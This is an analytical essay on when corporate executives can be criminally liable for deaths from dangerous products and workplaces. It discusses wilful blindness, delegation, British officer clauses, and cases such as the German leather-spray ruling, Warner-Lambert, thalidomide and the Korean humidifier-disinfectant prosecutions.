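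Delegating safety to someone competent is legally safer for an executive than forbidding discussion of it. Buell imagines that Albert, the golfer, hires a highly respected safety expert and asks to hear only about major costs. Buell thinks that if the plant then exploded, Albert might not be guilty even of criminal negligence.

Helen, at the third company, receives a monthly report on sales and returns that has no line for fires. She has never suspected a fault or discouraged anyone from reporting one. The only possible homicide charge would be based on criminal negligence, and it would be weak. Buell points out that nobody can be convicted of being negligent in general, so prosecutors would have to show that Helen should have noticed the risk of fire in particular. Proof that every other heater maker tracks fires would help them.

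An earlier failure of the same system would be stronger evidence. Buell gives the example of Brad, a bank chief whose bonus scheme tempts traders to falsify their accounts. If traders had already done this several times and Brad kept the scheme, Buell would consider him probably reckless.

Helen's company is at greater risk of conviction than she is. A court that accepts collective knowledge could convict the company of an offence that requires knowledge, because its engineers knew about the connector.

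### Evidence of what an executive knew

Prosecutors must show that an executive read and understood a warning, because its presence in the company's files proves only that someone wrote it. Wells Fargo, an American bank, fired more than 5,000 employees for opening accounts that customers had not requested. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, seems to have received a couple of warnings at most, and Buell suggests he may have overlooked them among everything else that reached his office.

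A reply is much stronger evidence of knowledge than an unopened attachment. Friedman's question at Purdue about having "all this chat on email" shows that he had read the message about abuse and thought about who else might see it. Minutes can show that an executive was in the room when engineers described a fault, but some GM employees told Valukas that they took no notes at critical safety meetings. Valukas called identifying any actual decision-maker "impenetrable", according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

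Subordinates can describe conversations that nobody wrote down, as Murphy's former colleague did in the bank case. But they may want to shift the blame, particularly if prosecutors have offered them leniency, so a dated message that supports their story is valuable.

Companies have a similar reason to cooperate. In March 2026 the Justice Department promised not to prosecute companies that report their own misconduct, cooperate and put things right, unless there are aggravating circumstances (*Department of Justice Releases First-Ever Corporate Enforcement Policy for All Criminal Cases*). Full cooperation includes handing over evidence about everyone substantially involved, whatever their rank, according to AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. This could expose senior executives, although those same executives may decide whether the company comes forward.

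How people respond to a warning can also suggest what they thought before it. In August 1984, investigators told the Bank of New England that McDonough's withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the latest withdrawal but did not. The appeals court held that the jury could treat this as evidence of the bank's earlier attitude.

### Experts, conflicting advice and hindsight

Executives often argue that they relied on experts. If an executive gave a competent expert all the facts and believed the answer, this is a good defence to a charge that requires knowledge. It may also defeat a charge of recklessness, because a person who has been credibly told that a heater is safe may no longer be aware of a substantial risk. But Sham could not rely on a lawyer's advice, because he had hidden the most important fact from that lawyer.

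Conflicting advice is a weaker defence. If one engineer calls a connector dangerous and another calls it harmless, an executive who sincerely believes the second does not know of a danger. But having heard that the connector may be dangerous can be enough for recklessness. A jury would want to know why the executive believed the second engineer, and whether an inexpensive further test could have settled the matter.

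Hindsight can make any warning look clearer than it was. Buell warns that a risk can look obviously excessive after an explosion even if it was hard to judge beforehand. Valukas's team collected more than 41 million documents, and a prosecutor in such a case would show the jury the few that mattered. Defence lawyers can respond by showing jurors everything else that reached the executive that week, though this works less well if the executive answered the warning.

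### Does the law reward ignorance?

Helen is legally safer than Ruth because she knew less, although customers died in both cases. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* argues that respondeat superior gives companies a similar incentive to keep any employee from learning too much, because a well-informed employee makes the company easier to prosecute. The collective knowledge rule removes that incentive for the company, but executives still have their own reasons to stay ignorant.

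Wilful blindness is only a partial answer because it covers executives who look away after they become suspicious, but not those who arrange matters early enough that they never become suspicious. Martin's order puts him at risk of liability once he has heard from the supplier, while Helen's report form protects her as long as nothing makes her doubt it.

A duty to inquire would deal with this more directly. *Park* already imposes one on executives in the food and drug business. Elliott proposes a related question for companies: did the company build a system that could gather and act on the information the law required? A court could ask this without deciding anyone's state of mind.

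Sending an executive to prison on the same basis would be harder. Buell sees the chief executive's duty as delegating properly, and doubts that courts can say precisely enough when someone has failed to do so. He also fears that executives would count as reckless if they spent anything less than everything the company had on preventing violations. That fear is exaggerated if the law names a specific duty, such as logging every reported fire, but it is a fair objection to a general crime of bad management.

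Lawmakers can also require an executive to sign a statement that a product has passed its safety tests. The signature shows who was responsible, and an executive who signs knowing that the tests failed has lied. But an executive who signs without knowing that they failed is in the same position as the employee in Nyquist and colleagues' example, who unknowingly certified something false. The requirement works better if executives must also state what they checked, because they cannot easily blame a subordinate for a false account of their own checks.

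Mandatory reporting to executives would change Helen's position most. If staff had to report every confirmed fire to a named executive within a few days, she would either learn of the fault or have to ignore the reports, and ignoring them could be evidence of wilful blindness. The rule would need a sensible threshold, because staff who fear punishment for leaving something out will report every scorched plug, and an executive with 10,000 reports can plausibly claim to have missed an important one.

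## Who in a large firm counts as responsible?

A rule that sends every report of a fire to a named executive also settles who has to respond. Few companies have to follow such a rule, and many people are usually involved in a dangerous product before it goes on sale. To identify who is responsible, a court can ask who ordered, approved or took part in the release, or who had a legal duty to act and did not. It can also apply a statute that specifies who is liable for the company's offence.

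Criminal law ordinarily starts with a person's own conduct, which suits small businesses such as Zaman's restaurants. In a large firm, this approach tends to catch people near the product, such as the engineer who chose the part. Buell notes that jurors in several high-profile cases felt prosecutors had made a scapegoat of a junior or mid-level employee. He thinks such employees have a kind of partial moral excuse, though not a legal one, if management's incentives made the wrongdoing likely.

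### The leather-spray case

If responsibility depends on duty, people who stayed silent can also be responsible. In the leading case, the *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), Germany's highest criminal court, the Bundesgerichtshof, upheld the convictions of four managing directors over leather sprays that had injured people's lungs.

The sprays came from a company that made shoe-care products and sold them through two subsidiaries. In late 1980 customers began to report coughing, fever and difficulty breathing after using the sprays. Doctors usually found fluid in the lungs. Some patients needed intensive care, though most soon recovered completely.

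The company looked for the cause but could not find it. It reversed a change in the amount of silicone oil in one spray, then removed the oil. In March 1981 it went back to a former supplier of another ingredient. The reports continued. In mid-April it stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but resumed within days because its own laboratory had found nothing.

On 12 May 1981 the parent company's four managing directors held a special meeting about the injuries. The head of the central laboratory told them that no test had shown the sprays to be toxic and that there was therefore no reason for a recall. He suggested hiring an outside institute to do more tests and putting better warnings on the cans. The directors agreed, and decided to consider a recall, a halt in sales or a public warning only if the tests revealed a "genuine product fault" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The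 heads of the two subsidiaries then adopted the same decision.

More people fell ill. The company recalled the sprays only in September 1983, after federal health officials intervened. Nobody had identified the harmful substance by the time of the judgment, but the courts ruled out every other cause and concluded that the sprays were to blame.

A court in Mainz convicted two of the parent company's four directors and both subsidiary heads. Of the other two directors, one had died and one was to be tried separately. The court treated four injuries before the meeting as negligent and 38 after it as intentional, because by then the directors foresaw more injuries and accepted them, which amounts to conditional intent. It gave the two parent-company directors suspended prison sentences of 18 months, gave one subsidiary head a suspended sentence of one year, and fined the other. It also fined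 the laboratory head for aiding the crime by informing and advising the directors inadequately, but the Bundesgerichtshof acquitted him.

### The duty to recall goods already sold

Ten of the 38 later injuries came from cans that the company made or distributed after the meeting. The court treated this production and distribution as the directors' own acts. In the other 28 cases, and in the four earlier ones, the company had already distributed the cans to sellers. The directors could be criminally liable for those injuries only if the law had required them to recall the cans.

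The Mainz judges had taken this duty from civil law, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products. The Bundesgerichtshof saw some merit in that but left the question open. It relied instead on a principle of German criminal law that anyone who wrongfully creates a danger must prevent the resulting harm. Selling the sprays had created the danger, so the directors had this duty even if they had not been careless at the time of sale. To convict them, the prosecution still had to prove that they were at fault in failing to carry it out.

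The legal scholar Bernd Schünemann had argued that a manufacturer's duty ends when the goods leave its control. Otherwise, he objected, a retired director would still have to prevent harm from old products, while a newly hired one would not. The court answered that a new director takes over the duty with the job, and that a retired one has to do only what is still in his power. It also thought the manufacturer was best placed to stop the injuries, because it receives the complaints and shops are more likely to act on a recall by the company that knows the product.

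The court also rejected the directors' other arguments. New warnings could not reach cans already in the shops. The directors remained responsible even though the health authorities were willing to accept milder measures. They were also not entitled to wait until chemists had found the harmful substance, because the pattern of injuries already showed a serious danger. The court accepted that the answer might be different if customers faced only minor harm and a recall might ruin the company. In this case, some injuries were life-threatening, and the sprays brought in only about 6 to 8% of turnover.

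### One vote on a board

The four parent-company directors each ran one department: chemistry, purchasing and technology, administration, or sales. A German director's duties under criminal law normally cover only his or her own department. But the Bundesgerichtshof held that the entire board must act in a crisis that affects the whole company. The injuries raised questions for every department, from whether to change the recipe to whether to keep selling the product. The chemistry director dominated the board, and a decision against him seemed practically impossible, but the other directors still had a duty to act.

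The company's rules required a majority of the board to order a recall, but the Mainz court had assumed that each director could have ordered one alone. The higher court therefore narrowed the duty, holding that each director had to do everything possible and reasonable to get the board to decide on a recall. None of the directors had proposed one.

A director could still argue that his colleagues would have outvoted him, so his silence changed nothing. This is a serious defence, because German courts normally convict someone of causing harm by failing to act only if the missing act would have prevented the harm. The court rejected it for the injuries after 12 May because the directors had jointly decided against a recall. That made them partners in the crime, and each was liable for what all of them had failed to do. The subsidiary heads became partners by approving the decision afterwards,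 before those injuries occurred.

No joint decision preceded the four earlier injuries, so the court needed another basis for liability. It held that when a recall requires several people to cooperate, everyone who withholds cooperation is a cause of the failure to recall. Otherwise, each director could escape liability by pointing to the others' inaction.

This is more an argument about what the law should be than a finding that any one director made a difference, but it is a good argument. Under the normal test, directors who blocked a recall by a single vote could each be convicted because each vote was decisive, while no member of a unanimous board could be convicted.

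The court did not have to decide how much a dissenting director must do, because nobody had dissented. A director who proposes a recall, explains the danger and votes for the recall has a strong defence, especially if the minutes record this. Whether that is "everything possible" depends on what else the director could do. In this company, the chairman of the supervisory board had the final say if the dominant director was outvoted, so a dissenting director could also have tried to persuade the chairman.

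### What delegation transfers and what it leaves behind

A chief executive cannot run every safety test in a large company, and the law does not require it. An executive who appoints a competent safety manager with enough authority, staff and money transfers responsibility for the daily work of testing products and acting on complaints. If the manager then misreads a test, the executive is not guilty merely for having made the appointment. An executive who gives the manager the title but keeps control of the budget and the power to stop a shipment transfers much less responsibility.

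An executive who delegates still has to choose a suitable person, check that the work gets done and step in when it goes wrong. German regulatory law expressly requires business owners and company directors to select and monitor supervisors carefully. A director who fails to do so can be fined if proper supervision would have prevented an employee's offence or made it much harder. Italy's workplace safety code of 2008 requires a written and dated delegation to someone with suitable experience, who must accept it in writing and have the necessary powers and budget. The employer must continue to supervise and cannot delegate the basic risk assessment.

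Most disputes concern the duty to step in. An executive may trust a good subordinate until there is a reason not to, such as a warning. John Park's reliance on "dependable subordinates" was a weaker excuse after the FDA's letter about Philadelphia. The leather-spray directors could reasonably have left the first few complaints to the chemistry department, but not a growing number of hospital cases that the department could not explain.

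Reporting a danger to a superior does not reliably relieve a manager of responsibility. A safety manager who has told the chief executive may have done all that the job allows, but one who could have stopped the shipment without asking anyone remains responsible for not stopping it.

### Officer clauses and neglect

British statutes often define who counts as responsible. Section 37 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* applies when a company commits a safety offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, or because of that person's "neglect". The officer is also guilty of the offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and a court can also ban the officer from running companies for up to 15 years.

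To convict an officer, prosecutors must prove that the company committed an offence, though they need not charge the company, according to *Proceedings against director, manager, secretary or other similar officer*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive. Consent means that the officer knew the important facts and agreed to run the business on that basis. Connivance also requires knowledge, and the British Safety Council's *Directors in the dock* describes it as "turning a blind eye" to an unsafe activity.

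An officer can be guilty of neglect without knowing of the breach, so neglect covers more cases. In *Regina v P Ltd and Another* (2007), a trial judge had ruled that prosecutors must show that the officer knew. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that knowledge was unnecessary if the circumstances should have prompted the officer to ask whether the right safety procedures were in place. The officer must also have failed to take a step that was part of his or her job, according to the New Law Journal's *Health and Safety* (2007).

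Ignorance protects an executive less under this test than under the law of manslaughter. HSE's *Legal responsibilities of employers* warns that directors cannot avoid a charge of neglect by organising the business so that they never hear of problems. Helen, the heater executive whose monthly report had no line for fires, never suspected a fault, but a prosecutor using an officer clause would ask whether she should have checked how the company tracked fires. Section 37 mainly concerns risks created by a business's work, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which punishes breaches of safety rules for consumer goods, has a very similar clause.

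In *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords considered what prosecutors must prove. Horlock and Snarr's *Proving it in reverse* recounts that Shaun Riley died while driving a dumper truck on a building site. A jury convicted his employer, the main contractor and a director of both companies, although nobody established exactly how the accident happened. According to Casemine's *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the Lords held that prosecutors needed to prove only that the companies had exposed workers to a real risk. The companies then had to show that they could not reasonably have done more.

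The director's guilt still depended on his own consent, connivance or neglect. His statement showed that he had controlled the operation, and the jury could infer neglect from that. Lord Hope added that this inference is harder to draw the further an officer's responsibilities are from the danger. Officer clauses are therefore easier to use against the managing director of a building contractor than against the chairman of a multinational.

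The clause does not cover everyone called a manager. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal quashed the convictions of a man who managed a bookshop from day to day. The judges said that a similar clause in a fire-safety statute was aimed at people with real authority to set the company's policy, not at "underlings". In *Armour v Skeen* (1977), however, a Scottish court upheld the conviction of a regional council's director of roads, who had never written the safety policy that the council told him to write for his department. He was not a director in the company-law sense, but his authority made him a similar officer.

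Prosecutors sometimes charge directors with neglect as well as manslaughter. In *R v Lion Steel*, three directors faced both charges after an employee died. The manslaughter charge required a gross breach of each director's own duty of care, while the neglect charge, under section 37, alleged only that the company's failure to protect people working at height was attributable to the directors' neglect.

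Some countries go further. In Ireland, once a company has broken safety law, a court may presume that its directors consented, connived or were negligent unless they show otherwise, according to Local Government Lawyer's *In the line of fire*. Australia and South Korea impose safety duties directly on senior executives. HSE, by contrast, tells its inspectors that unjustified prosecutions could make senior managers refuse to accept explicit responsibility for safety. Any test that depends on a person's role has this drawback, because people can avoid the role.

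### Naming a manager before anything goes wrong

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 partly solves this problem by letting the regulator make a company name a responsible manager. The Act requires social-media sites, search engines and some other online services to deal with illegal content and protect children. When Ofcom, the communications regulator, demands information from a company, it can also require the company to name a senior manager who is in a position to ensure that it complies. If the company then commits an offence, for example by withholding the information or giving false answers, the named manager is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. Managers have a defence if they did not know they had been named or had been in the post too briefly to act. Some of these offences carry up to two years in prison.

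These offences punish named managers for obstructing the regulator, not for harm that a child suffers on the site. Another provision of the Act comes closer to punishing unsafe services. If Ofcom finds that a company has broken certain duties to protect children and orders it to put things right, the company commits a crime if it ignores the order without a reasonable excuse. An officer clause much like section 37 extends liability to senior people whose consent, connivance or neglect led to the offence. Because the company has already been investigated and told what to do, its executives can hardly say that they did not know what the law required. But children may be harmed before Ofcom issues an order, and until then no executive can commit this offence.

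### The reckless decision that makes a bank fail

After the financial crisis of 2008, Parliament created an offence for the people who run banks. Under the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, a senior manager of a bank, building society or large investment firm is guilty if

1. he or she took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take available steps to prevent it,
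2. he or she knew at the time that carrying it out might cause the institution to fail,
3. his or her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position, and
4. carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

The offence applies to people in designated senior roles, which normally need a regulator's approval, so a prosecutor does not have to argue about who counts as an officer. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

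Under this wording, a director cannot rely on the argument that one vote made no difference. A senior manager who votes for the decision has agreed to it, whether or not the vote was needed, and the decision, rather than the individual vote, must cause the failure. The wording is more lenient on silence than the leather-spray case, since a manager who said nothing and could not have prevented the decision may escape liability.

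The offence took effect in March 2016, too late for the decisions that led to the crisis, and no prosecution under it is known. Few banks have failed since then. One was Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary, which the Bank of England sold to HSBC for £1 in March 2023 after the American parent collapsed. That case also shows why causation would be hard to prove. A bank may fail because of a panic elsewhere, or after years of decisions by different people, and a prosecutor has to connect the failure to one decision and show that the accused saw the danger when it was made. The offence may have made some bankers more careful even without prosecutions, but nobody can tell from the court record.

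### One release, four approvals

The approaches can lead to different answers about the same product. Suppose a large British heater company wants to launch a new model before winter. The head of product proposes the launch. Tests show connectors overheating in 3 of 200 heaters, and the safety lead signs the release form on condition that engineers replace the part within two months. The chief executive approves the launch after reading a summary that mentions "a minor connector issue, being resolved". The board sees only the launch date and sales forecast, and approves unanimously.

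The engineers never replace the part. In the third month, they all receive reports of fires, but nobody proposes a recall. In the fourth month, a customer dies in a fire caused by a heater bought in the first week.

| Person | Conduct at the launch | Duty to act after the fires | Officer clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Strong case if he had read the test results | Must press for a recall, or order one if he has the power | Applies only if he helps to decide company policy |
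| Safety lead | Knew of the fault and signed | Must warn the people who can order a recall | May not apply if she is too junior; otherwise, not checking on the repair may be neglect |
| Chief executive | Approved, but knew little | Must stop sales and put a recall to the board | Applies; the summary should perhaps have prompted a question |
| Board members | Approved without knowing of the fault | Each must press for a recall | Applies to directors, but neglect is harder to prove before the fires |

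A court that looked only at the launch would probably find the strongest evidence against the safety lead. She knew the most about the fault, and she signed the form. She may also have been the only person who tried to get the fault fixed. If prosecutors charged only her, other safety leads might stop recording their doubts.

Once fires were reported, the chief executive and every board member had a duty under the leather-spray rule to work for a recall, however little they had known at the launch. The safety lead's duty was limited to what she could do, and a clear written warning might have been enough. An English prosecutor could not rely on the German rule and would have to prove a personal duty of care for manslaughter or use an officer clause.

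Under an offence for products modelled on the one for banks, liability for the launch would depend on what each person knew at the time. The board members approved the launch without knowing of any danger, so they would not be guilty of an offence for that decision. Their later decision to keep selling would be different, because by then they knew about the fires. But the heater that killed the customer had been sold months earlier, and stopping sales would not have protected people who already owned one. Prosecutors would have to rely on the failure to recall the heater, and the offence would have to cover a decision the board never formally took.

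## What link must be proved between the decision and the injury?

In the example of the British heater company, the directors ordered no recall when reports of fires arrived, and a customer died a month later. Even if the law required them to order one, prosecutors would still have to prove that their failure caused the death. Many owners ignore recall notices. If prosecutors cannot show that this customer would have returned the heater in time, a manslaughter charge based on the failure to recall will probably fail.

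Homicide requires two links between conduct and death. Factual causation, or the "but-for" test, means that the death would not have happened without the accused's conduct. Legal causation means that the death was foreseeable enough and that no later event broke the chain of causation.

The but-for test alone would count far too many events as causes. The customer would also be alive if the shop had been closed on the day of the purchase, but nobody blames the shopkeeper for opening. Legal causation excludes such remote contributions. It also determines whether someone else's act after the sale breaks the chain of causation. An owner who plugs a faulty heater into a cheap extension lead probably does not break the chain, because any heater maker can expect that. An arsonist who uses the heater to burn down a house is much more likely to break it.

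### The chewing-gum factory explosion

Courts disagree about how much of the chain of events must have been foreseeable. The best-known American case on this question concerns a factory in Long Island City, New York, where Warner-Lambert made Freshen-Up chewing gum. Workers coated the gum by hand with magnesium stearate, a powder that stopped it sticking to the machines. The powder is normally safe, but a dense enough cloud of it can explode if ignited.

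In February 1976 the company's insurer warned that the dust in the gum area had passed that density, and recommended an exhaust system and changes to the electrical equipment. The managers discussed proposals and made some changes, but the company decided to modify the machines so they would no longer need the powder. By 21 November it had modified only one, and the factory was still using about 500 pounds of powder a day. At about 2:30 that morning, workers were sweeping and blowing dust off a machine and the pipes above it, which filled the air with a "heavy fog". A small explosion at the machine set off a much larger one. More than 50 workers were hurt, and six of them died.

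A grand jury indicted the company and four individuals: the vice president for manufacturing, the director of safety and security, the plant manager and the plant engineer. Each faced six counts of reckless manslaughter and six of criminally negligent homicide. In *People v. Warner-Lambert Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed the indictment before trial.

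The court accepted that the managers knew of a general risk of explosion, and assumed that the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. But nobody had established what ignited the dust. One theory was that metal parts of the machine had broken and given off sparks. Another was that the liquid nitrogen used to cool the machine had condensed oxygen out of the air, and a moving part had then struck the liquid oxygen. The court called the evidence speculative and found too little proof that the managers foresaw, or should have foreseen, the physical cause of the explosion.

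Prosecutors had argued that the managers would be guilty whatever ignited the dust, even if it was lightning or an intruder's match. The judges answered that this would hold the managers responsible for any explosion until the dust was gone. They relied on an earlier case in which robbers had left a drunk man, without his shoes or glasses, beside an unlit road in freezing weather, and a passing driver had hit and killed him. The robbers were guilty because their conduct was a "sufficiently direct" cause of his death. The court thought they would not have been guilty of his death if a hunter's stray bullet had killed him.

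The ruling rests on the sound principle that a homicide conviction should reflect the risk the accused chose to take. A death that happens in a freakish way is partly bad luck. Without such a limit, prosecutors could treat any safety lapse followed by a death as homicide, and their remark about lightning gave the court a reason to set a limit.

The court described the event too narrowly. The insurer had warned of a dust explosion, and one killed the workers. The insurer's advice to change the electrical equipment suggests that sparks were an obvious concern, and witnesses testified that the machines had overheated or shed metal parts before. A spark is an ordinary hazard in a factory, more like a car on a road than a hunter's bullet. The court could have required an ordinary kind of trigger without requiring proof of which one it was. This is roughly the Model Penal Code's test, under which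 a reckless person is responsible for a result within the risk he or she knew about, and for some results outside it if the harm is of the same kind and not "too remote or accidental". Under that test, a jury would probably have heard the case.

Explosions and fires also tend to destroy the evidence of what started them, so the New York rule gives the most protection to managers who tolerate the risk of an explosion or fire. The rule could matter a great deal for a battery that leaks flammable gas, if nobody can find out what lit the gas. It matters less for a product like the faulty heater, whose connector both overheats and starts the fire.

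### When nobody knows how a product does harm

Courts do not always need to know how a product injures people. In the leather-spray case, German judges upheld convictions even though no chemist had identified the harmful substance. Two decades earlier, a court in Aachen had faced a similar problem over thalidomide, a sleeping pill sold in Germany as Contergan. According to picture alliance, a German photo agency, about 10,000 children worldwide, roughly half of them in Germany, were born with severe malformations after their mothers took the drug during pregnancy. Despite warnings from experts, it stayed on the market until November 1961.

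Seven executives of Chemie Grünenthal, the manufacturer of thalidomide, went on trial on 27 May 1968 for negligent homicide, negligent and intentional bodily injury, and breaches of the law on medicines. The judges concluded that thalidomide had caused both nerve damage in people who took it and malformations in children exposed before birth. In their view, legal proof required judges to be fully convinced by all the evidence, but did not require scientists to have explained every step by which the drug caused harm. Scientists did not identify the main protein through which thalidomide damages embryos until 2010.

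The executives were nevertheless never convicted. In 1970 Grünenthal agreed to pay 100 million marks in a settlement for the affected children, and on 18 December that year the court discontinued the trial. German law allows this when guilt is slight and the public interest does not require a verdict, and the Belgian broadcaster BRF gives slight guilt as the reason. The case therefore failed over the executives' personal fault, not over causation. It is useful authority on proving that a drug does harm, but no higher court reviewed the finding.

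The evidence about thalidomide was also unusually clear. The malformations were otherwise so rare that, if an affected child's mother had taken the drug at the critical stage of pregnancy, the drug was almost certainly the cause. Asthma and lung cancer are harder to trace to a single cause because many people get them anyway.

### A raised risk and a particular patient

Suppose 10 in every 100,000 people get a lung disease each year, but among users of a certain product the rate is 15 in every 100,000. The product accounts for 5 of those 15 cases. If nothing else distinguishes the patients, the chance that it caused any particular user's illness is 5 in 15, or one in three. The table shows how this chance grows with the size of the increase.

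| Yearly cases per 100,000 non-users | Yearly cases per 100,000 users | Extra cases | Chance that the product caused a given user's illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 990 | 99% |

A patient who sues must show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. If these figures are the only evidence, the product must have more than doubled the number of cases. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. No court sets a percentage for reasonable doubt, but even if the product multiplied the cases by ten, one case in ten would have had another cause.

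The calculation assumes that the product caused illness in five people who would otherwise have stayed healthy and did not affect the other ten. But the product may also have made some of those ten ill sooner or more severely. The yearly totals could look much the same, but the product would have contributed to more than a third of the illnesses.

Evidence about the individual can also change the odds that the product caused the illness. A doctor may find an unusual pattern of scarring, or learn that the patient fell ill within weeks of first using the product and had never smoked. Prosecutors also have to show that the increase in cases is real. With an average of 10 cases a year, chance would produce 15 or more in about one year in twelve, so a single year's figures for 100,000 users would prove little.

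With enough data, prosecutors could be confident that the product had made about five people ill and still be unable to prove that it caused any particular person's illness. Such evidence is of little use for a manslaughter charge, because prosecutors have to name a victim.

### The Korean humidifier disinfectants

In South Korea, many victims of humidifier disinfectants had used more than one harmful product. Families added the disinfectant to the water in their humidifiers to keep it free of germs, then breathed in the mist. People began to report deaths and lung injuries in 2011. The Korea Times (2024) reported that by 2023, 5,691 people had qualified for state-backed compensation, of whom 1,262 had died.

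The brands contained different chemicals. In August 2011 the health ministry identified two of them, PHMG and PGH, as the suspected cause of the lung injuries, according to 한국법률일보, a legal newspaper. Oxy Reckitt Benckiser, the Korean subsidiary of a British company, sold a PHMG product labelled as safe for children. Courts convicted several Oxy staff of causing death and injury through professional negligence. In January 2018 the Supreme Court upheld a six-year prison sentence for Shin Hyun-woo, a former head of the company.

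Humidifier Mate, made by SK Chemical and sold by Aekyung Industrial, contained two other chemicals, CMIT and MIT, and the evidence that these caused harm was weaker. In January 2021 a Seoul court acquitted the former chief executives, Hong Ji-ho of SK Chemical and Ahn Yong-chan of Aekyung, because prosecutors had not proved that the chemicals caused the victims' illnesses. One victim wept at a press conference after the verdict, Jeon and Bak (2021) reported in *Court Acquits Defendants in the First Trial on Humidifier Disinfectants*. In January 2024 the Seoul High Court overturned the acquittals. It sentenced Hong, Ahn and a former SK Chemical managing director to four years each but did not detain them, according to Daum's *Former CEOs of SK and Aekyung sentenced to prison*.

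Of the 98 victims named in the charges, only four had used Humidifier Mate or its sister product alone. The other 94 had also used disinfectants from other makers, mainly ones containing PHMG, and nobody could say how much each product had contributed to their injuries. The High Court dealt with this by treating the executives as joint offenders with the people already convicted over the PHMG products. It reasoned that companies in a mass market must expect consumers to use rival brands, and that all the makers therefore shared a duty of care. It was then enough that their combined negligence had contributed to the injuries.

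South Korea's highest court, the 대법원 (2024), rejected this in December 2024 and quashed all the convictions. Under Korean law, people can be jointly guilty of a crime of negligence only if they communicated with each other or were jointly aware of the breach of duty. These makers had developed their products separately, from entirely different ingredients. The High Court had based its reasons on consumers and public policy, not on what the accused knew. The judges added that such reasoning could extend joint liability without limit in an age of online shopping. They left open a different outcome where one company copies or improves a rival's product and both versions have the same defect.

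The ruling did not find that CMIT and MIT were harmless. The case went back to the High Court because that court had never decided whether the executives' own negligence had caused the injuries. The High Court must also reconsider whether the charges came too late, because it had rejected that defence on the assumption that everyone was a joint offender. At the new trial, on 16 October 2026, prosecutors asked for five years in prison for both Hong and Ahn (홍 and 김, 2026, *'가습기살균제 참사' 前SK케미칼·애경산업 대표, 파기환송심서 금고 5년 구형*). No verdict is known.

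The Supreme Court was right that a company should not be guilty of a rival's negligence merely because they share customers. But the result is uncomfortable, because each maker becomes harder to convict as more dangerous products reach the market. If either of two products alone would have injured a patient, a strict but-for test could clear both makers.

The law could instead allow the conviction of anyone whose product contributed substantially to the injury. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to adopt that test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), where a man had died after taking heroin and several other drugs. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death but could not say that he would have lived without it. The Court held that this was not enough under a federal law that increases a dealer's sentence when a death results. Even under the looser test, prosecutors in the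 Korean case would still have to show that CMIT and MIT contributed to each victim's illness. The four people who used no other brand may be their best evidence.

### Punishing the danger or the sale

Another former head of Aekyung, Ko Gwang-hyun, went to prison for a crime that did not require proof that the chemicals had injured anyone. He received two and a half years for ordering staff to destroy evidence about the disinfectant, as Kim reported in *Supreme Court Confirms Prison Sentence for Former Aekyung Industrial CEO*. Legislators can also make it a crime to endanger people or to sell a dangerous product, so that prosecutors do not have to prove that a particular product injured a particular person.

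The Model Penal Code makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt. New York had a similar offence in 1976, but the Warner-Lambert indictment did not include it. To convict the managers of that offence, prosecutors would have had to prove that they consciously ignored the risk of a dust explosion, but not what made the spark. A narrower French offence applies to someone who deliberately breaks a specific safety rule and so exposes another person to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability.

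Statistics can be good evidence of danger even when they cannot prove what caused one patient's illness. In the lung-disease example, the rise from 10 cases to 15 directly measures the harm the product does. But the product raises each user's risk by only one in 20,000 a year, and a court may not consider that a serious danger to "another person". As with manslaughter, prosecutors could point to the total risk from all sales, but the wording fits a factory full of explosive dust better than a small risk spread over a large population.

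If the offence is the sale itself, prosecutors do not have to prove that the product injured anyone, because the legislature has already decided which products are too dangerous to sell. The American misdemeanor of shipping adulterated food works this way. In 1976, after the thalidomide disaster, West Germany passed a medicines act that bans the sale of a drug once there is a well-founded suspicion that it does more harm than medical science considers acceptable. Anyone who deliberately breaks the ban can be imprisoned for up to three years, even without proof that the drug injured a particular patient. Under such a law, the Grünenthal trial could have focused on when the warnings became strong enough to support that suspicion and which executives knew of them.

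These offences usually carry lighter sentences than homicide, and a conviction does not establish that anyone died because of the product. Bereaved families may find that inadequate. But prosecutors can bring the charge while the product is still on sale, before anyone has died.

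## What do prosecutions over workplace deaths show?

Lawmakers were punishing employers for dangerous machinery long before they regulated most consumer goods. Britain's Factory Act of 1844 required mill owners to fence off moving parts. A manager who removes a machine's guard to finish an order makes much the same choice as one who ships a heater with a doubtful connector before winter, because both risk somebody's life for output or lower costs.

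Workplace deaths are usually easier to prosecute than deaths from products. A worker dies at a known time and place, using equipment that the employer controls, and safety inspectors may already have complained about the same hazard. A customer, by contrast, uses a product out of the maker's sight and may misuse it. If prosecutors seldom convict senior executives over workplace deaths, they can expect even more difficulty convicting them over deaths from products.

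### A six-month offence aimed at the employer

Under the US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the only offence covering deaths is an employer's wilful violation of a specific federal safety standard that causes an employee's death. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, or a year for a second conviction. By comparison, an executive can face up to a year for a first conviction over mice in a food warehouse. The offence does not cover injuries, however severe, or hazards for which the government has written no standard, although the Act's civil provisions do cover those hazards.

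The offence rarely reaches executives because it applies to employers, and the Act defines an employer as a person in business "who has employees", which normally means the corporation itself. In *United States v. Doig* (1991), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a manager on a Milwaukee sewer tunnel, where an explosion had killed three workers, was not the employer. It also held that prosecutors could not instead charge him with helping the company commit its offence. A few trial judges have accepted that an owner may count as the employer if he and the company are practically the same, which makes the offence easier to use against the head of a small firm.

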